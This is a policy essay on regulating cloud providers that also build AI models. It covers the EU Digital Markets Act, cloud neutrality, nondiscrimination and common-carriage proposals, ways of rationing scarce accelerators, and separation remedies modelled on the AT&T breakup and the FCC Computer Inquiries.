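Article 6(2) fits cloud best, and the DMA's preamble specifically extends it to data that businesses generate when they use a gatekeeper's cloud. Manganelli's examples include performance figures, usage patterns and logs of requests. Amazon could not use such data from Anthropic's service to improve its own competing models. This addresses a risk that Anthropic disclosed to investors, and the Data Act's switching rules have no equivalent. But enforcement would be difficult because outsiders can't easily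 see what a provider's engineers have looked at.

The data access duties could also help customers who use several clouds at once, because the DMA requires free access where the Data Act still allows at-cost fees. Manganelli even applies Article 6(9) to whole workloads and their configurations, which stretches the text, since it concerns data that users provide or generate.

Article 5(7) of the DMA might reduce lock-in from identity systems. Article 2(19) defines an "identification service" as one that verifies the identity of end users or business users by any technology, although Manganelli writes that the DMA doesn't define the term. A cloud provider's sign-in system plausibly qualifies. But the start-up would have to rebuild its permission rules, which determine what users may do rather than verify who they are. Even a full ban on tying wouldn't make those rules portable, though it would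 let customers choose another identity service.

The Commission could fill some of these gaps without a new law. Article 12 allows it to extend a duty from one kind of platform to another, so it could apply Article 6(7) or 6(12) to cloud. It would probably do this through the third investigation, whose report is due around May 2027. Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen*, reported in late November that the Commission wanted to impose additional duties on AWS and Azure.

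### Cloud neutrality

Manganelli thinks Article 6(6) already supports a broad duty, which he calls cloud neutrality. The idea is based on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must carry all websites and apps equally. Under this duty, a designated cloud provider could not favour its own applications over rival ones that run on its infrastructure.

This would resemble the rules for telephone companies that own a network and also sell services over it. Regulators can require such a company to give rivals the same prices, technical conditions and timetables as its own retail business, or at least comparable ones. Under a similar rule for AI, Microsoft could not give its own model team faster servers or lower prices than an independent developer gets on Azure. The Commission could set the details under Article 8, which lets it specify how a gatekeeper must comply.

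The idea is attractive because cloud companies supply their own competitors, but Article 6(6) is a weak basis for it. The text protects users who want to switch between applications, and it doesn't mention the prices or computing capacity that application makers receive. Article 6(12) covers fair access for businesses, but legislators limited it to three kinds of platform. A court might well ask why they wrote that list if Article 6(6) already gave cloud customers much the same right. Manganelli himself calls an amendment to Article 6(12) the most direct solution.

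### What Amazon and Microsoft object to

AWS argues that the Data Act already regulates cloud comprehensively. According to Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*, the company also said that another layer of overlapping rules would undermine European competitiveness and that the Commission's assessment risked deterring investment. The Data Act and the DMA do overlap on data portability, but they overlap much less on the use of customers' data and self-preferencing, the parts of the DMA that matter most to AI developers who compete with their cloud provider.

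The investment argument is harder to assess. When the Commission announced its preliminary view, nine months after the Data Act began to apply, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to record investment in public cloud infrastructure. This is weak evidence that investment would hold up under the DMA, because companies plan data centres years ahead and the DMA would add new obligations.

Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. The objection has merit, especially on AI, because Google supplies, part-owns and competes with Anthropic much as Amazon does, and Google's cloud business has been gaining market share. Rules that bind only Amazon and Microsoft would leave developers who rely on Google's TPUs without the DMA's protection against misuse of their data. Google's growth also casts some doubt on how entrenched AWS and Azure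 are, but it doesn't make it easier for their existing customers to leave.

### Whether common standards would slow new features

A standard can slow development if providers must wait for agreement before changing an interface, or must keep supporting an old one that few customers need. It can also make new features less worth building if rivals can copy them sooner.

The Data Act reduces these risks. Article 35 requires standards to allow for technical advances and new functions, and functional equivalence covers only shared features. AWS can therefore release a feature that no other cloud has, but customers who come to rely on it are locked in again.

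Kubernetes shows both effects. The hyperscalers have still added their own features on top of its common core, and the start-up would have to rework much of what it built on those features when it moved. But providers adopted Kubernetes voluntarily because customers wanted it. A standard written by a committee and imposed by law could fit their services less well.

The risk also depends on what the standard covers. File formats, storage commands and sign-in methods change slowly, so common rules for them should do little harm. Accelerators gain new hardware features with each generation, and a fixed standard for kernels would leave those features out or delay their use. Frameworks such as PyTorch already provide a common layer above the chips, and their developers can update them faster than a standards body could. Regulators would do better to start with identity systems, because these cause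 serious lock-in and change much more slowly than chips.

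## Nondiscrimination and common carriage compared with separation

Switching clouds does little to help an AI developer if every provider it could move to also sells AI models and gives its own models priority. Nondiscrimination duties address this risk. The DMA's self-preferencing rule doesn't cover the order in which customers get chips, so advocates of equal treatment want broader duties.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge "reasonable and just" prices, publish them and stop discriminating between customers. Before then, some large shippers had benefited from secret deals. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* gives the example of Standard Oil, which received preferential rates. A proposal to impose such duties on cloud has to spell out what providers must do rather than just call the duties common carriage, because Reid (2024),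 in *Uncommon Carriage*, questions whether common carriage is a coherent field of law.

Three proposals take different approaches to nondiscrimination and common carriage. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) explains how the traditional rules for railways and utilities could apply to each layer of the AI supply chain. Ramzanali offers a draft bill. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls for a dedicated regulator and utility-style rules in *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (May 2025).

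None of these proposals treats nondiscrimination as a full replacement for separation. The Open Markets Institute wants nondiscrimination rules and also wants the hyperscalers' parent companies to sell their cloud businesses. Ramzanali wants both policies too, although he writes that each "works on its own". Narechania and Sitaraman call nondiscrimination a useful addition to separation and also an alternative to it, though perhaps only a second-best one. They point out that an independent cloud company could still choose its customers and charge them different prices. Even if Microsoft owned no part of OpenAI, for example, Azure would have good reason to favour it because it is such a large customer.

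### What equal treatment would require

Ramzanali's draft bill is the most detailed of the three. It would ban cloud providers from discriminating between "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. Users include the provider's own units, its partners and the companies it has invested in.

The bill would also ban specific practices, including bundling cloud with unrelated products and favouring affiliates when supply is short. As under the DMA, a provider couldn't use private information about its customers' activity to compete with them. It could use that information only to run or improve its cloud services, for example to plan capacity.

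The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, a 2025 submission on a planned EU law, gave more detail on prices. The three proposals differ most on prices and enforcement.

| | Narechania and Sitaraman | Ramzanali | Open Markets Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets service | All comers, with limited exceptions | No discrimination between similar customers | All comers |
| Prices | Public and uniform; regulators sometimes set them | Public, with no volume discounts or free credits | Public and proportionate to cost, with no discounts tailored to one customer |
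| Provider's own models | Same treatment as rivals | Same treatment as rivals; also covers partners' models | No privileged access |
| Enforcement | Audits or complaints | FTC, Justice Department, states and private lawsuits | A dedicated regulator |

Requiring uniform prices may not be enough to protect a rival AI developer. If a cloud provider raises its published price by $1 per accelerator-hour, a rival that runs 50,000 accelerators all year pays about $438 million more. The provider's own model unit pays the higher price too, but that money stays within the company. For this reason, regulators have sometimes set prices as well as requiring them to be equal. Competition from other clouds also limits such increases, but less when chips are scarce.

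Ramzanali's bill has a strong penalty: injured customers could sue for three times their losses. But a lawsuit can take years, and a developer waiting for chips for a training run needs an answer within days. A specialist regulator could act faster if it already had the facts. The Open Markets Institute proposes requiring providers to report how many accelerators of each type they have and how much capacity customers use or reserve, which would help a regulator check a provider's claim that it has nothing left to rent.

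### Dividing 100,000 accelerators

Equal treatment is hardest to define when chips are scarce. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators. Its own model unit wants 60,000, a rival developer wants 50,000, and 40 smaller customers want 1,000 each. Proportional rationing gives everyone two thirds of what they ask for, which seems fair but rewards anyone who exaggerates their needs.

| Who exaggerates | Provider's unit gets | Rival gets | Smaller customers get |
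|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40,000 | 33,300 | 26,700 |
| Provider's unit asks for 135,000 | 60,000 | 22,200 | 17,800 |
| Rival asks for 100,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Smaller customers ask for 73,300 in total | 32,700 | 27,300 | 40,000 |
| Everyone doubles their request | 40,000 | 33,300 | 26,700 |

Each party can get everything it wants by exaggerating while the others are honest. If they all double their requests, nobody gains, and the regulator no longer knows how many chips anyone needs. The provider could make requests binding, so a rival that asked for 100,000 chips would have to pay for all of them if more supply arrived. This would restrain the rival more than the provider's own unit, which would owe the money to its parent company.

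A different rule removes the reward for exaggerating. It gives every customer an equal share, except that nobody gets more than they asked for, and it divides any surplus equally among those who want more. In this example, the smaller customers get their full 1,000 each, and the provider's unit and the rival get 30,000 each. Neither of those two can get more by asking for more. But a large developer might open several accounts to get several shares, so the regulator would have to check who owns each customer. The rule also favours small customers over developers with large training runs, which a government may not want.

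An auction makes outside customers back their requests with money, but it doesn't restrain a provider whose own unit bids, because the provider pays itself. Suppose an hour on an accelerator is worth $3 to the rival, $2.20 to the next outside customer and $2 to the provider's unit. If the unit stays out of the auction, the rival wins at just over $2.20. If the unit outbids the rival at $3, the company forgoes that $2.20 and gets $2 worth of computing. Shutting out the rival therefore costs the company only about 20 cents an hour, whereas an independent developer that also valued the hour at $2 would lose $1 by making the same bid. The unit could also bid up to $2.90 and then drop out, which would cost the rival an extra 70 cents an hour.

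Ramzanali's bill would require the provider to publish its policy for prioritising customers, but it doesn't specify a rationing method. Ramzanali also exempts fully private clouds, data centres that a company runs for its own use. A hyperscaler might avoid rationing altogether by arguing that machines it has never offered to customers fall under this exemption, and then reserving its newest chips for its own models.

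### When two customers are alike

Many disputes under the draft bill would depend on whether two customers are "similarly situated". A developer that commits to 50,000 accelerators for five years bears a risk that a customer renting by the hour does not, and its commitment makes the data centre easier to finance. A lower price for that developer may simply reflect these differences.

Ramzanali would ban committed-spend and volume discounts altogether. The Open Markets Institute's wording seems to allow a discount that reflects lower costs and is open to everyone. Publishing the terms isn't enough to prevent discrimination, because a provider could offer a discount to anyone who commits $100 billion over ten years, knowing that almost nobody but its partner can afford to. Allowing only discounts that match real savings is better than banning them all, since a ban would raise prices for the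 customers who make new data centres easier to build. But a regulator would then have to examine the provider's costs.

Custom chips are harder to compare. According to Ramzanali, Microsoft designed its Maia 100 accelerator in partnership with OpenAI. Early access to such a chip could be fair compensation for engineering work or a favour to a partner. Charging every customer the same price for each chip also does little for a rival whose software runs only on Nvidia GPUs if the provider's own models run on cheaper in-house chips. A regulator could require the provider to release new chips to everyone on the same day, but someone has to test them on real models first, and the provider's own model team is the obvious choice.

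### The case for removing the motive

These difficulties are a large part of the case for separation. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argues that a company has a motive to discriminate when it competes with businesses that depend on its infrastructure. Conduct rules target the resulting behaviour but leave the motive in place, while separation removes it by putting the two businesses under different owners. Khan found that lawmakers who chose separation did not need proof that a company had discriminated, because they considered the motive and ability enough of a threat.

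Separation should also be easier to enforce. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a regulator only has to establish whether a company is in a forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, it has to audit prices and service or rely on complaints from customers, who may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

Ramzanali's bill shows how much a separation law's reach depends on its wording. Starting one year after the bill passed, a company that sells cloud infrastructure or platform services could not own, control or hold a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. A beneficial interest includes access to competitively sensitive information, so a minority stake like Google's in Anthropic could count. Microsoft would have to separate Azure from Microsoft 365. The bill has no minimum size, so it would probably also force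 SpaceX to choose between renting out computing power and owning xAI. Taken literally, "uses" would stop a cloud company from owning almost any modern business, much more than Ramzanali's argument about conflicts of interest requires.

### What happened to the telephone companies

American regulators have tried conduct rules, full separation and several options in between. *The Network Utility* (Werbach, 2011) recounts how experts in the 1960s speculated about a "computer utility". Businesses would use distant computers over telephone lines, much as they use the cloud today. Data-processing companies depended on the telephone companies, which wanted to enter the same business.

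The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded with three sets of rules, known as the Computer Inquiries. A separate antitrust case led to the breakup of AT&T, which owned most of the country's telephone system. Khan describes all four remedies.

| Remedy | What the telephone companies had to do | Did the motive to discriminate remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer I, 1971 | Offer data processing only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment | Yes, but discrimination was easier to detect |
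| Computer II, 1980 | AT&T and GTE had to use separate subsidiaries; smaller companies only had to sell basic transmission separately | Yes |
| Computer III, 1986 | Give rivals equal access to basic network functions and keep accounts that prevented cross-subsidy | Yes |
| AT&T settlement, 1982 | AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies | No, as between local and long-distance service |

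Computer I combined a separate subsidiary with a nondiscrimination duty. A telephone company couldn't give its subsidiary better facilities, earlier installation, higher quality or lower prices than it gave rivals. A 1956 settlement had similarly required IBM to sell data processing through a subsidiary and treat that subsidiary like any independent company.

The FCC soon had trouble deciding which services counted as data processing, because some both processed and transmitted data, so it replaced its original definitions in 1980. In 1986 it stopped requiring separate subsidiaries because it concluded that its rules had imposed "significant costs" in lost efficiency and innovation. A federal appeals court twice rejected the change because the FCC hadn't properly explained why weaker safeguards would prevent discrimination. The FCC's experience is therefore evidence that separation reduces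 efficiency and innovation, but it doesn't show that equal access and separate accounts are enough to prevent discrimination.

A court reviewing the AT&T restrictions in 1987 described how a telephone company could harm competitors that relied on its network. It could charge more for the lines they used, lower the quality of those lines, study their traffic, or design its own services around network changes it hadn't yet announced. A cloud company could harm competitors in similar ways through computing prices, connection speeds, usage data and the delivery dates of new chips.

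In the AT&T case, the Justice Department argued that banning discrimination would not be enough unless the government also removed the motive to discriminate. The settlement separated AT&T from its local companies, but it still required those companies to give every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. It also needed court oversight, and Judge Harold Greene supervised it for twelve years and ruled on requests to change it.

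AT&T's long-distance rivals, such as MCI and Sprint, grew after the breakup. The local companies became independent and opened their networks at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which change helped rivals more. Congress replaced the settlement with a new law in 1996, and regulators later allowed many of the industry's companies to merge.

The economic reasoning behind the AT&T breakup also applies only partly to today's cloud market. That reasoning, known as Baxter's Law after the official who led the case, applies to monopolies whose prices the government regulates. Such a company can't charge rivals more for access, so it has a stronger motive to profit by taking over the markets they compete in. Cloud companies set their own prices, so this motive is weaker. Tying those prices to costs, as the Open Markets Institute proposes, would strengthen the motive. Price regulation and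 separation are therefore more complementary than they seem when presented as alternatives.

### A separate subsidiary for AI models

Forms of separation short of a breakup could also work for AI. Google could move Gemini into a subsidiary with its own managers and accounts, and have it rent TPUs under a written contract. A regulator could then compare that contract with Anthropic's. It could also prohibit cloud staff from sharing information about Anthropic with the Gemini team. *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a policy brief by Von Thun and Colville for the Open Markets Institute, includes this kind of functional separation as an option alongside full separation.

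An AI subsidiary would make unequal treatment easier to detect, but Google's shareholders would still profit when Gemini won customers from Claude. The subsidiary's payments for chips would also stay within the group, so it could still outbid a rival at little cost to the group. Paying the subsidiary's managers according to its own profits would help by giving them a reason not to overpay, but the parent company would still have an incentive to favor Gemini.

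### What separation could cost

The strongest objection to separation is that a company that builds chips, data centres and models can adapt each to the others and share what it learns without negotiating a contract. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators could keep chips and cloud together and separate both from models, which would preserve part of this benefit. Microsoft's work with OpenAI on the Maia chip also shows that a model developer and a chip designer can cooperate without being the same company, although the two had close financial ties that a strict separation law would forbid.

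Separation might also reduce the number of accelerators that developers can rent. Ramzanali acknowledges that his bill, which exempts private clouds, would not stop companies such as Meta from building data centres for their own models. Google could respond to the bill by selling its ordinary cloud business and keeping its AI data centres for Gemini. Anthropic would lose a major supplier once its contracts ended. Removing the exemption would prevent this, but it would also stop AI developers from building their own data centres, one of the few ways they can become less dependent on the hyperscalers.

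The effect of separation on investment is uncertain. A parent company can use profits from advertising or software to build data centres before customers have paid for them, while an independent cloud company would have to raise more of that money from lenders and investors. But Ramzanali argues that separation could raise the value of the businesses and attract customers who don't want to buy from a competitor. The risk of lower investment matters more during a shortage, when a delay in building data centres hurts the same small developers that the law is meant to protect.

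To separate cloud from AI, lawmakers would also have to decide where one ends and the other begins. Suppose an AI developer lets customers run their own programs on its machines alongside its model. If the law treated that as a platform service, the developer would be a cloud company and could no longer build models. The FCC faced the same problem with services that combined data processing and transmission, and AI products change faster than telephone services did.

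### Whether cloud needs new rules at all

Some opponents reject both remedies. *The European telecoms regulatory framework* (Abecassis, Ryder and colleagues, 2024), a report commissioned by AWS, argues that cloud and telecommunications are too different for the same rules and that extending telecoms regulation could harm European consumers and businesses. One important difference is that most homes once had no alternative to a single telephone line, whereas a developer can choose among three hyperscalers and a growing number of smaller clouds. Manganelli nevertheless considers cloud closer to telecommunications than to app stores or search engines, because software companies buy access to infrastructure from a company that also competes with them.

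Recent events give some support to leaving the market alone. OpenAI's models reached all three major US clouds without a law requiring it, and Google and several newer providers have gained ground on AWS. But OpenAI and Anthropic had bargaining power. A start-up that needs 1,000 accelerators during a shortage has no such power and could be delayed, as the start-up in the FTC's study was.

Existing competition law is unlikely to impose neutrality on cloud providers. Ramzanali notes that American courts have become less willing to impose neutrality in antitrust cases. Manganelli explains that EU law on abuse of dominance generally applies only when one company is dominant, and no single cloud provider is. New separation and neutrality rules have also been hard to enact or keep in place in the United States. Ramzanali told The American Prospect that bipartisan support for separating digital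 businesses had not been enough to pass a law. Neutrality rules for internet providers took effect, but the FCC repealed and revived them as its leadership changed, until a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.
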